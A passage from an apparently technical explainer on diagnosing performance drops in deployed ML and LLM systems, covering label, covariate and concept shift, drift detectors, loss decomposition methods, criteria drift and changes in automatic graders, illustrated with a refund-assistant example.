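Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend separately testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance, which requires labels.

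### Estimating a label shift

Label shift also tends to change the inputs, but measuring it from them requires an assumption. Suppose the refund assistant must judge from a customer's message whether a parcel is lost or late. In January the shop checks 1,000 cases with the courier and finds that 200 parcels were lost and 800 were late. The assistant said "lost" for 180 of the lost parcels and 80 of the late ones, so it was wrong in 10% of cases. In June it says "lost" for 42% of messages, up from 26% in January, and nobody has checked these cases with the courier.

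If this is label shift, the assistant still recognises 90% of lost parcels and still mistakes 10% of late ones for lost. With π as the share of parcels that are lost,

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.42

so π = 0.4. The share of lost parcels has doubled and the assistant is still wrong 10% of the time.

If it is covariate shift, each kind of message is as likely to concern a lost parcel as it was in January. To keep the sums short, let the assistant's verdict stand in for the kind of message. In January, 80 of its 260 "lost" verdicts were wrong, as were 20 of its 740 "late" verdicts. The error rate in June is then

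0.42 · (80/260) + 0.58 · (20/740) ≈ 14.5%

and only about 31% of the parcels are lost. The data are identical in both calculations.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) work through a similar case in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They show that a method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift will get it wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Choosing between the two assumptions therefore requires knowledge of the situation. If the courier has started losing more parcels, label shift is more plausible, because a lost parcel causes the message.

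### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a pure concept shift

Suppose the shop decides on 45 days and June's customers send exactly the same questions as January's. The average age of a purchase and the share of questions from abroad stay the same. The assistant's answers and its confidence in them also stay the same, apart from ordinary variation, because they depend only on the questions and an unchanged model. Only the right answer to the 80 questions about purchases between 31 and 45 days old has changed, and the unlabelled data do not contain right answers. If the assistant used to refuse all 80 correctly and still refuses them, the share of customers it treats correctly falls from 94% to 86%, but no statistic calculated from the questions changes.

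Garg and colleagues prove more generally that even someone who knows the old joint distribution and the new mix of inputs perfectly can work out a model's new accuracy only if further assumptions leave a single possibility for the new P(Y | X). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that a larger unlabelled sample gives a better estimate of the mix of inputs but cannot reveal which of the possible labelling rules produced the data.

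Experiments agree with the theory. Solozobov introduced artificial shifts into a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions and monitored it without labels. The monitoring detected every covariate and mixed shift but missed the concept shifts that left the inputs unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that in two domains such shifts did not change any of its label-free measures at all. The measures could hardly have changed, since the inputs were the same by design, so these results mainly confirm that the software worked.

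Solozobov notes that fraudsters aim for pure concept shift when they adapt their methods while keeping their transactions looking normal. In the refund example, the shift would probably be mixed. Customers who have read the new help pages may write "your site says 45 days", and a test on the messages could detect the new wording. That result would show that customers are writing differently, but not that they are owed different refunds.

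### Monitoring errors as labels arrive

With labels, the shop can monitor the failure rate directly. Cerqueira and colleagues list several well-known methods for this. CUSUM, one of the oldest, adds up failures in excess of an allowance. Let e be 1 if a conversation fails and 0 if it passes. After conversation t, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 0.10)

The allowance of 0.10 is halfway between January's failure rate of 6% and June's 14%. At 6% the total keeps falling back towards zero, while at 14% it rises by an average of 0.04 per conversation. If the shop sets the alarm at 5, detecting a jump to June's rate will take roughly 100 graded conversations. A higher setting gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Other monitors have the same trade-off. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate leaves its expected range, and ADWIN tests for a change in the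 average within a variable-length window of recent results.

These monitors are hard to compare on real data because nobody knows exactly when the real changes happened. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, inserted changes at known points and ran 14 detectors on them. Three lesser-known detectors, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, did best across the different kinds of change. But shuffling also removes seasonal patterns, so a detector could raise more false alarms in a shop with a Christmas rush than it did in the benchmark.

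Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop runs an ordinary test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent weeks is 64%. Sequential tests that remain valid however often the shop checks avoid this problem. Solozobov points to e-processes, which work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

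The shop could start with a stake of 1 and bet against the claim that the failure rate is still 6%. After each failure it multiplies the stake by 0.14/0.06, or about 2.33, and after each pass by 0.86/0.94, or about 0.91. If the failure rate is still 6%, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check after every conversation and raise an alarm at 20, and the total risk of a false alarm is at most 5%. If the failure rate is 14% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 80 conversations.

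In this simple version, the stake dwindles to almost nothing if the assistant works well for months, and it takes a long time to recover when something does go wrong. Changepoint detection methods deal with this by allowing for a change at any date, and they are evaluated by the delay between the change and the alarm. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) detects changes without needing the new labels, by assuming that only the labels' frequencies can change.

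*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones, using a model's predictions to fill in the missing labels. Its limit on false alarms holds even if the predictions are poor. An alarm indicates a change in P(Y) if P(X | Y) is assumed fixed, or a change in P(Y | X) if P(X) is assumed fixed.

### When labels are late or scarce

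*STUDD* (2021), a paper on drift detection without labels, points out that labels may arrive at once, after a delay, for only some inputs, or never. A bank learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer reports it, days or weeks later. A hospital may wait years to find out whether a prediction about a patient was right. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period.

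The refund shop can grade a sample the next morning, but if its graders still apply an outdated rule, their labels will be out of date too. Complaints that the shop upholds are better evidence of what customers were owed, but they take weeks to settle. They also come mostly from people who were refused, because hardly anyone complains about a refund they shouldn't have received.

One way to estimate accuracy without new labels is to use the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold on old, labelled data so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new answers above the same threshold is the estimate of the new accuracy. On a range of image and text benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But if the refund limit changes while the questions stay the same, the estimate will stay at 94%. Solozobov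 similarly notes that a popular open-source method tends to overestimate performance after a concept shift, because the model's confidence doesn't fall.

Another approach is to collect only a few labels. Pham and colleagues cluster recent inputs and ask experts to label a sample of no more than about 1%. They spread those labels to similar inputs, train a second "inspector" model on the result, and raise an alarm when the deployed model and the inspector disagree more often. On a private dataset at Ericsson, their method's alarms were 57.1% more precise than those of a leading rival, with 99% fewer labels.

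The refund shop can apply the same idea by hand. In a random sample of 100 conversations, only about eight would involve purchases between 31 and 45 days old. If the shop suspects that the refund limit is the problem, it should instead grade 100 conversations about purchases in that age range, using graders who know what the shop has actually decided.

### How much of the drop the mix explains

Once the shop has labels for both months, it can ask how much of the fall from 94% to 86% comes from the change in its customers. The earlier figures, in which only 65% of foreign questions passed, allowed the mix to explain everything. In the milder version, domestic questions pass at 95% and foreign ones at 90% in January. With 20% of questions from abroad, the overall rate is

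0.80 · 95% + 0.20 · 90% = 94%

If the foreign share rises to 40% and nothing else changes, it becomes

0.60 · 95% + 0.40 · 90% = 93%

The mix alone costs one point, and the observed drop is eight. The rest must have happened within the two groups. Suppose June's grades show that domestic questions now pass at 92% and foreign ones at 77%, which gives the observed total:

0.60 · 92% + 0.40 · 77% = 86%

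The split of one point for the change in mix and seven for something else depends on the order of the calculation. With June's pass rates and January's mix, the total would have been 89%, which attributes three points of the loss to the change in mix and five to changes within the groups. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the gap between foreign and domestic questions has grown from 5 points to 15, so each extra foreign question lowers the total more at June's pass rates than at January's. Anyone dividing the loss has to decide how to treat this overlap.

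### Three ways to divide a loss of performance

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over all the possible orders. They borrow the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players, and treat each shifted distribution as a player. Let C be the set of shifts that might have happened, and let Val(A) be the change in performance if only the shifts in A happen. The share of shift d is

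Attr(d) = (1/|C|) · Σ [Val(A ∪ {d}) − Val(A)] / binom(|C| − 1, |A|)

where the sum runs over every set A of shifts that does not include d. The shares always add up to the total change. With two shifts the formula is just the average of the two orders, so in the refund example the mix accounts for (1 + 3)/2 = 2 points and the changes within groups for (7 + 5)/2 = 6.

To estimate performance under shifts that never happened in isolation, the method reweights the old data to resemble the new. It assumes that every kind of case in the new data also appears in the old, that the shifts are independent of each other, and that analysts have recorded every relevant variable and know which ones cause which. Analysts need this causal knowledge because, as in the lost-parcel example, the correct attribution for the same data can depend on whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

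Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They took data on patients from the Midwestern United States, removed some of the older patients to create a known shift in age, trained the model on the rest, and applied it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they added more older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

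Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the observation that one can only compare right answers across two periods for inputs that occur in both. They define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the old data P and the new data Q:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on input x under the old and the new P(Y | X). The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

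- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the cost of moving from the old mix to the shared one
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the cost of the change in P(Y | X), measured on the shared inputs
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the cost of moving from the shared mix to the new one

A large first term means that familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, and a large third term means that the model does badly on inputs that used to be rare. In the refund example, the shared mix is 72% domestic and 28% foreign. The three terms account for 0.4, 5.8 and 1.8 points of the drop. The first and third terms, which reflect the change in mix, add up to 2.2 points.

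This method needs no causal graph, but it needs some labelled data from the new setting and can assess a change in P(Y | X) only where the old and new inputs overlap. In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method attributed a substantial part of the loss to P(Y | X). A new model that also used education, still trained only on West Virginia data, was 70% accurate in Maryland. The apparent change in the relationship between people's characteristics and employment was therefore largely due to the missing variable.

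Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, fix the order of the shifts in advance. They split the inputs into baseline variables W, such as age and sex, and further variables Z, such as diagnoses. With a 0 for the old distribution and a 1 for the new one, E₁₁₀ is the average loss with the new W, the new Z and the old Y. The decomposition replaces one distribution at a time:

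- baseline term: E₁₀₀ − E₀₀₀
- further-variables term: E₁₁₀ − E₁₀₀
- outcome term: E₁₁₁ − E₁₁₀

For the refund drop, with country as the only input, this gives one point for the mix and seven for the outcome. A second level shows which variables contribute to the second and third terms. It scores each set of variables by how well a shift in those variables alone would explain why performance changed by different amounts for different groups of people. The score is similar to the R² of a regression, and Shapley values divide it among individual variables. The method also needs overlapping inputs. It doesn't require a known causal graph, but it relies on a hypothesis about what a shift in only some of the variables would look like. It provides confidence intervals, which matter when there are few new labels.

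Feng and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy fell from 70% for patients in general to 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because the two groups had different diagnoses. Checking which variables had changed helped little, since nearly all of them had. The accuracy of a second model, which predicts whether people have public health insurance, fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. This time the outcome term accounted for most of the drop, and annual income contributed most to that term.

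| Method | Points due to the mix | Points due to changes within groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Cai and colleagues | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Feng and colleagues | 1.0 | 7.0 |

Under all three methods, the mix accounts for the smaller part of the refund drop. The difference between one point and two comes from the choice of method, not from the shop's customers, so the shop shouldn't read much into it.

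More recent work looks for the groups or variables most affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of performance, then searches for the variables responsible. In the refund example, this would point to the foreign questions, which lost 13 points while domestic ones lost three. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) look for a small set of variables whose relationship with the right answer has changed, and report that their method needs few samples from the new setting.

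The three decompositions in the table also assume that the same model answered in both periods. The refund shop's vendor updated the model, so the losses within groups include any damage from the update. The shop can separate this part by having the January model answer June's questions, as before. *TRACE* (2026), designed for cases where a model has been replaced, gives an upper limit on the resulting change in error. The limit is made up of a penalty for the difference between the models, a penalty for covariate shift, and two terms for the gap between performance on a sample and performance in general. It helps in deciding whether a replacement is safe to deploy, but it does not show how much each part contributed to the actual change.

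### A changed world and a changed rule look the same

Suppose the shop has ruled out the update and traced the losses within groups to a real change in P(Y | X). It still doesn't know whether the world or the definition of a right answer has changed. Imagine that the shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, parcels take two days to arrive, and the shop's records contain the order date but not the delivery date. The right answer is then "refund" up to day 32 after the order.

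In one case, a strike at the courier stretches delivery to 17 days. The refund limit is still 30 days after delivery, so customers are now owed refunds up to day 47. In another case, parcels still take two days, but the shop extends its limit to 45 days after delivery, so customers are also owed refunds up to day 47. If customers ask the same questions in both cases, correctly graded records will be identical, and no statistical test on those records can tell the cases apart, however many records there are.

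If the shop adds delivery dates to its data, the strike becomes a covariate shift. Parcels arrive later, but the right answer for a given order date and delivery date has not changed. The new refund limit remains a concept shift. Adding a variable separates the two only if someone thinks of the right one and has a record of it, as with education in the employment example. If some concept shift remains after the shop has added every variable it can think of, the cause could be a new rule or another fact that nobody recorded.

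Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a large outcome term may reflect a real difference between populations, a missing variable, measurement error or a different definition of the outcome. Castro and colleagues use the term "annotation shift" for cases in which people label the same images differently, for example because the definition of a class has changed. By contrast, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tests whether a change in the composition of borrowers or a covariate shift can explain a credit model's decline, and attributes whatever remains to "intrinsic model degradation". If a bank had changed its definition of default between the two dates, this method could count the effect of that change as model degradation.

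## Testing whether the scoring rule or the grader has changed

Grades alone can't show whether the world or the scoring rule has changed. But a bank that changes its definition of default usually writes down the new one, as does a shop that changes its refund limit, so anyone can compare January's rule with June's. This comparison takes a few minutes and should come before any statistical analysis.

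Comparing the texts isn't always enough, because g(x, y) in the pass-rate formula combines a scoring rule with a grader, the person, program or model that applies it. The shop might change "30 days" to "45 days" in its marking guide while its graders keep following the guide. Or the guide might stay the same while a grader picks up the new limit from the help pages, as in the earlier example. Both changes would produce the same grades, but comparing versions of the guide would reveal only the first.

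*RubricCraft* (2026), which audits the criteria people give to model graders, identifies the evidence a grader sees as another source of error. If June's graders receive the conversation without the order record, they can't distinguish a purchase on day 12 from one on day 38, whichever rule they use.

### Two-by-two rescoring

To measure what a change of rule does to the scores, the shop can grade the stored outputs from both months under both rules. The same graders should do all of it, in mixed order and without knowing which month a conversation came from. Suppose that this gives the following numbers of passes out of 1,000:

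| | 30-day rule | 45-day rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| January outputs | 940 | 870 |
| June outputs | 860 | 925 |

The June assistant passes 80 fewer conversations than the January assistant under the 30-day rule, but 55 more under the 45-day rule. The two rules give different results only for purchases between 31 and 45 days old. January's sample contains 80 of these, of which the assistant refused 75 and refunded five by mistake. Under the 45-day rule, those 75 passes become failures and the five failures become passes, so January's total falls from 940 passes to 870. June's sample contains 75 such purchases, of which the assistant refunded 70 and refused five, so its total rises from 860 to 925.

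The two rules give the same result in all the other conversations, where the pass rate was 94.0% in January (865 of 920) and 92.4% in June (855 of 925). Chance could easily produce that difference. So 70 of the 80 lost passes are refunds that the 45-day rule allows. This fits the earlier replay, in which the new model lost only about one point. The replay used January's help pages, so the model had no 45-day limit to follow.

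The table would look different if the assistant had become worse. If the June assistant had treated the 31-to-45-day purchases as before but made 80 more mistakes elsewhere, it would have scored about 860 and 790, 80 lower under each rule. If neither the assistant nor its customers had changed, both rows would be 940 and 870. A shop that moved its graders to the 45-day rule between the two samples would then have recorded a fall from 940 to 870 with no change in the assistant. The lower score would still matter, because some customers who are now owed refunds would not be getting them.

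Comparing scores across a row isolates the effect of the rule, because the outputs are the same. Differences down a column could come from the system or from June's customers asking different questions. To isolate the system, the shop should replay the same questions through the old and new models and fill the two rows with their answers.

The method also depends on graders switching rules when told to. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this for model graders on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The researchers kept each conversation and answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, so the verdict should have reversed too. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. A fairly small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty,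 although the researchers checked pairs by hand.

A model grader that doesn't apply the new rule would score June at about 860 in both columns, and the shop would wrongly conclude that its assistant was worse under both rules. Before using a model grader, the shop should test it on some refunds and refusals from around day 38 and check that its verdicts reverse when the rule changes.

### Fixing the new rule before looking at the outputs

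The 45-day column is only useful if the shop chose 45 days for its own reasons. Suppose instead that someone on the web team typed 45 days on the page by mistake and the assistant followed it. A manager reading June's failures then noticed 70 refunds on late purchases and wrote a 45-day rule to match. The table would contain the same four numbers, and the assistant would appear to have acted correctly even though it had given 70 refunds in error.

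A rule written to fit June's outputs will favour them, which makes the test circular. In the extreme case, a rule that counts whatever the June assistant did as correct gives June 1,000 passes out of 1,000. Splitting the sample doesn't help. A manager could write the rule from half of June's conversations and test it on the other half, but the assistant refunds late purchases in both halves, so the rule would fit the second half too.

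So someone with authority over refunds has to write and approve the new rule, including the date it takes effect, before anyone involved looks at the outputs. The date matters because a refund on day 38 was still a mistake if the assistant granted it before the limit changed. If people have already read the outputs, the shop needs evidence of the decision that predates their reading, such as meeting minutes or a dated email.

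Zhang and Yang (2026) used a stricter version of this precaution in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, an experiment on model graders. Before each stage, they stored digital fingerprints of their prompts, settings and analysis code. Anyone can detect later edits by checking the final versions against these fingerprints. A team can do much the same by sending the new rule to someone outside the team before grading starts.

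### Using a change of definition directly

Once the shop has an approved rule, it doesn't need a drift detector to discover that the right answers have changed. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) studies what a learning system can do when it has both the old and the new definition. Because the cause of the concept shift is known, the system can work out which old labels are affected.

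The method uses both definitions, in a form a computer can run, and a record of which conditions decided each old label. It compares the definitions to find the old labels that could have changed. If a fraud rule moves its threshold from 5,000 to 3,000, only transactions between those amounts need to be checked again. In the refund example, only purchases between 31 and 45 days old need to be rechecked.

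Other conditions can narrow the search further. Suppose the shop refunds an item only if it is within the time limit and undamaged. A damaged item gets no refund under either limit, so its old label is safe. Likewise, if faulty goods are always refundable, changing the time limit doesn't affect their labels. Lamaakal proves that for definitions built from "and", "or" and "not", a record is safe if an unchanged condition like these blocks every route by which the change could affect the final answer.

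The system applies the new definition to the remaining records and corrects the labels that changed. People label the cases that a program can't settle. The system then updates the model using the new labels and a sample of the safe records, so that the model stays accurate where the old labels still hold.

Lamaakal tested this on four datasets covering payments, census records, network traffic and citations between papers, using invented rule changes. These included moving thresholds, adding or removing conditions, and replacing "and" with "or".

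| Approach | Accuracy | Affected records found | Records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the old model | 82.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 s |
| Detect drift with ADWIN, then retrain | 87.6% | 66.0% | 28.4% | 441 s |
| Use the change of definition | 92.3% | 94.6% | 14.7% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 100% | 993 s |

The comparison with ADWIN, one of the error monitors described earlier, is unequal because ADWIN has to detect a change that the other method receives as an input. But it fairly represents what a team loses when it knows about a new rule and doesn't tell the people who maintain the model. The 94.6% is harder to explain, because in theory the method never misses an affected record if both definitions are fully executable. The implementation or the data must have departed from the proof's assumptions.

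When nobody has recorded a revision, researchers have to infer it. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (Stępka and Stefanowski, 2025) compares conditions before and after a drift, looking at the data, the model's predictions, and the changes to an input that would reverse a prediction. On synthetic data, these comparisons are used to distinguish a shift in the inputs from a relabelling. They can't show whether a new rule caused the relabelling, as with the courier strike in the previous section.

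The refund limit suits Lamaakal's method because it is a number. Many of the criteria people apply to a language model's answers, such as "polite" or "explains the decision clearly", can't be run as code, and people may not know exactly what they mean by them.

### Criteria drift

People may even need to see some outputs before they can write their criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Who Validates the Validators?* using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's answers. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as instructions to a model grader. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen then keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

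The participants were nine industry practitioners, recruited through a Twitter post, who had built products with language models. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more of the model's answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

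Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes their criteria. Some participants went back to change earlier grades, and one twice failed an output just to stay consistent with previous grades, without believing it was bad.

The study had only nine participants, most of them doing the same task, and no comparison group that graded without revising criteria. Participants had little time to repeat the process. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. They compare this with courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. That is plausible, but a session of under an hour can't show whether criteria settle after a month of grading.

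### Error or discovery

Whether criteria drift is a mistake depends on why the criterion changed. The hashtag case looks like a discovery, because the outputs revealed an ambiguity in the written criterion. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to omit Nike if it appeared only as a hashtag, while another wanted "Nike" without the "#". EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which only looked for the "#" character.

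The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is more doubtful. The participants may have realised that their criterion was too strict for any real use, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes and lowered the bar, and their grades don't show which.

The same thing can happen with refunds. One grader reads about a slow foreign parcel, notices the flaw described earlier (the 30 days run from the order date), and starts passing late refunds on such parcels. Another reads hundreds of curt replies and stops marking curtness as a fault, although customers dislike it as much as they did in January. Both graders have become more lenient, so their June grades can't be compared with January's until someone regrades the January conversations.

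One check is to ask for a reason for the new criterion that doesn't mention how often the assistant does something. "Foreign customers had only nine days to decide" passes because it is about what people need, while "the assistant always writes like that" fails. Another check is to ask someone who hasn't seen the outputs whether the new criterion makes sense.

Later work has mostly adopted the idea of criteria drift without testing it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes it as the starting point for a scoring tool called Attune, and *RubricCraft* names EvalGen as its closest precedent. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) comes closer to a test. Its human evaluators assessed chatbots' answers in two rounds and became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but they tended to trust an answer because it had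 many sources, without considering whether the sources were genuine or relevant. This change in grading looks more like an error than a discovery.

A direct test would use two groups of graders with the same written criteria. One group would start with January's outputs and the other with June's, and then both would grade the same mixed set. If the groups disagreed with each other more than graders within each group did, the outputs they saw first would have changed their standards.

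Criteria drift also makes it harder to fix the rule in advance. The shop can let its graders develop their criteria on a practice set of unlabelled January and June conversations, mixed together. Someone with authority then approves the criteria, for reasons that don't depend on what the assistant did, and the graders apply them unchanged to a fresh sample. Mixing the months prevents graders from deliberately favouring one version, but they can still get used to a fault that both versions share.

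### Silent changes in automatic graders

An automatic grader can also change, because its vendor can replace it. An early case involved Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a text is. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took a public dataset that the service had scored before September 2020 and rescored the same text in February 2023. The number of prompts that counted as toxic had fallen by almost half, from 21,744 to 11,676.

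This mattered because researchers often copied old scores from earlier papers and compared them with new ones. HELM, a benchmark that had tested 37 language models, scored each model's answers when the model was added and did not update the scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers, 13 models got different results on the main toxicity measure and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its answers were the same. One measure of toxicity also fell from 33.2% to 23.6% for a toxicity-reduction method published only months earlier, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the drop.

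The newer scores may well have been more accurate, since the service's developers retrained it to fix known weaknesses. The mistake was to compare scores from different versions. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the old outputs together with the new ones. That will be impossible with this grader once the service shuts down, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says will happen after 31 December 2026.

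Many teams now use a language model as the grader, which researchers usually call a judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges, including four successive releases from one company, on four datasets. According to Zhang and Yang's summary of the results, moving from one release to the next did not reliably improve accuracy.

Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals, and each pair behaved differently. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on a constructed set of proposals, but on a more ordinary pool the difference was small enough to be chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its scores had become almost useless.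 It still wrote a specific comment on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals.

A change in the average score therefore reveals only part of what a new grader does. Zhang and Yang distinguish three problems and recommend a different response to each:

- Every score moves up or down but the order stays the same. A correction to the scale can fix this.
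- The grader ranks the outputs differently. Someone has to score the old outputs again.
- The grader gives nearly everything the same score. The team shouldn't use it for that task.

A new grader could fail 30 of the refund shop's conversations that the old one passed and pass 30 that the old one failed. The pass rate wouldn't change, but 30 of the failures the shop reads would be the wrong ones.

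When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, the differences between their judgements hardly shrank, so the new judge knowing more doesn't fully explain the change. Asking several model judges to confirm each other's grades is also risky. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that model judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgement.

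### Anchor sets, pinned versions and overlapping graders

The usual way to detect a change in the grader is to have it periodically rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with agreed scores. Since the outputs don't change, a lasting change in their scores must come from the grader or its instructions. For benchmarks like HELM, Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend rescoring a control set whenever a new model is added, and rescoring all the earlier models if its scores have changed.

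Suppose the refund shop has 100 anchors with agreed grades under the 30-day rule, and 20 of them concern purchases between 31 and 45 days old. In June, a grader gives a different grade on 17 of those 20 but on only two of the other 80. This grader has almost certainly started using the 45-day limit. If the disagreements had been spread evenly, with four among the 20 and 16 among the 80, the grader would have changed in some more general way.

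The example also shows the main weakness of anchors: their agreed grades can go out of date. After the shop adopts the 45-day rule, a grader who applies it correctly will disagree with the anchors' old grades. The shop should then agree on new grades for the same conversations and keep the old ones for comparisons with January. If the graders are human, it should also mix the anchors into ordinary work without marking them, because people may grade more carefully when they know they are being tested.

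Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses anchors for continuous monitoring. The main monitor tracks the scores of new outputs, and a second tracks the gap between the current judge's scores and human scores on the anchors. Both use the kind of betting test described earlier. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set waiting period afterward, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the system.

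Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. In one test, a newer Gemini model silently replaced the judge. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

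The new Gemini judge was more lenient, so it couldn't have set off the main alarm, which responds only to falling scores. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it made the system look worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the lower scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries.

Too few anchors can be misleading. In another test with a harsher judge, the main alarm went off long before the sparse anchors had provided enough evidence, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. Li also tried the common practice of repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new anchor score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers in which nothing had changed.

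By design, the method attributes the problem to the judge even when both the judge and the system have changed, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. After dealing with the judge, a team still has to check the system again.

Pinning a model grader helps prevent the changes that anchors detect. A team pins a grader by recording its exact version and refusing automatic upgrades, and it should also keep the grading prompt and settings fixed. But vendors sometimes retire the models used as graders. When a replacement is due, the old and new graders should both mark the same conversations for a while. If the old one passes 860 of June's 1,000 conversations and the new one passes 890, the extra 30 passes come from the change of grader, and the shop shouldn't report them as an improvement. The same applies when one human grader takes over from another.

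Subtracting those 30 from every later score only works if the new grader is more lenient by the same amount on everything. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma 4 was stricter than its predecessor on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could have fitted both. Even a straight-line formula fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in the gap between the two versions' scores. The shop can compare June with January more safely by having the new grader mark January's stored conversations too.

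Having the old and new judges score the same real outputs also guards against an unrepresentative anchor set. Gemma's shift was about three times as large on the anchors as on the ordinary pool, so the anchors overstated it. For a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the shift, with the newer judge stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

### Evaluation blindness

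A team that doesn't check its graders may see a healthy score while the system fails. Bajaj calls this evaluation blindness, and defines it as a failure during which the measurements look the same as they would in a working system and no other signal reveals the problem. The blindness is "incidental" if an available check would have revealed the failure but nobody had set it up, and "structural" if no check on the available signals could have. If the refund assistant maintains its 94% pass rate while refusing people who are owed money, the blindness is incidental as long as the shop keeps a record of the complaints.

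The paper sorts failures of deployed systems into six classes:

- Model Drift, the broad class mentioned earlier
- Infrastructure, such as slow or overloaded servers
- Integration, such as out-of-date documents in a search index
- Evaluation, where the measurement itself is at fault
- Safety and Compliance, such as leaked personal data
- Operational, such as a missing alert or a warning that reaches the wrong team

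The evidence is 50 incidents, of which 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and news reports. The other 14 are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company cases. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no alert went off and people found out through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. We can't infer from this share how common silent failures are in general, because incidents that reach a court or a newspaper are unusually serious, and minor failures that an alert caught in time rarely become public.

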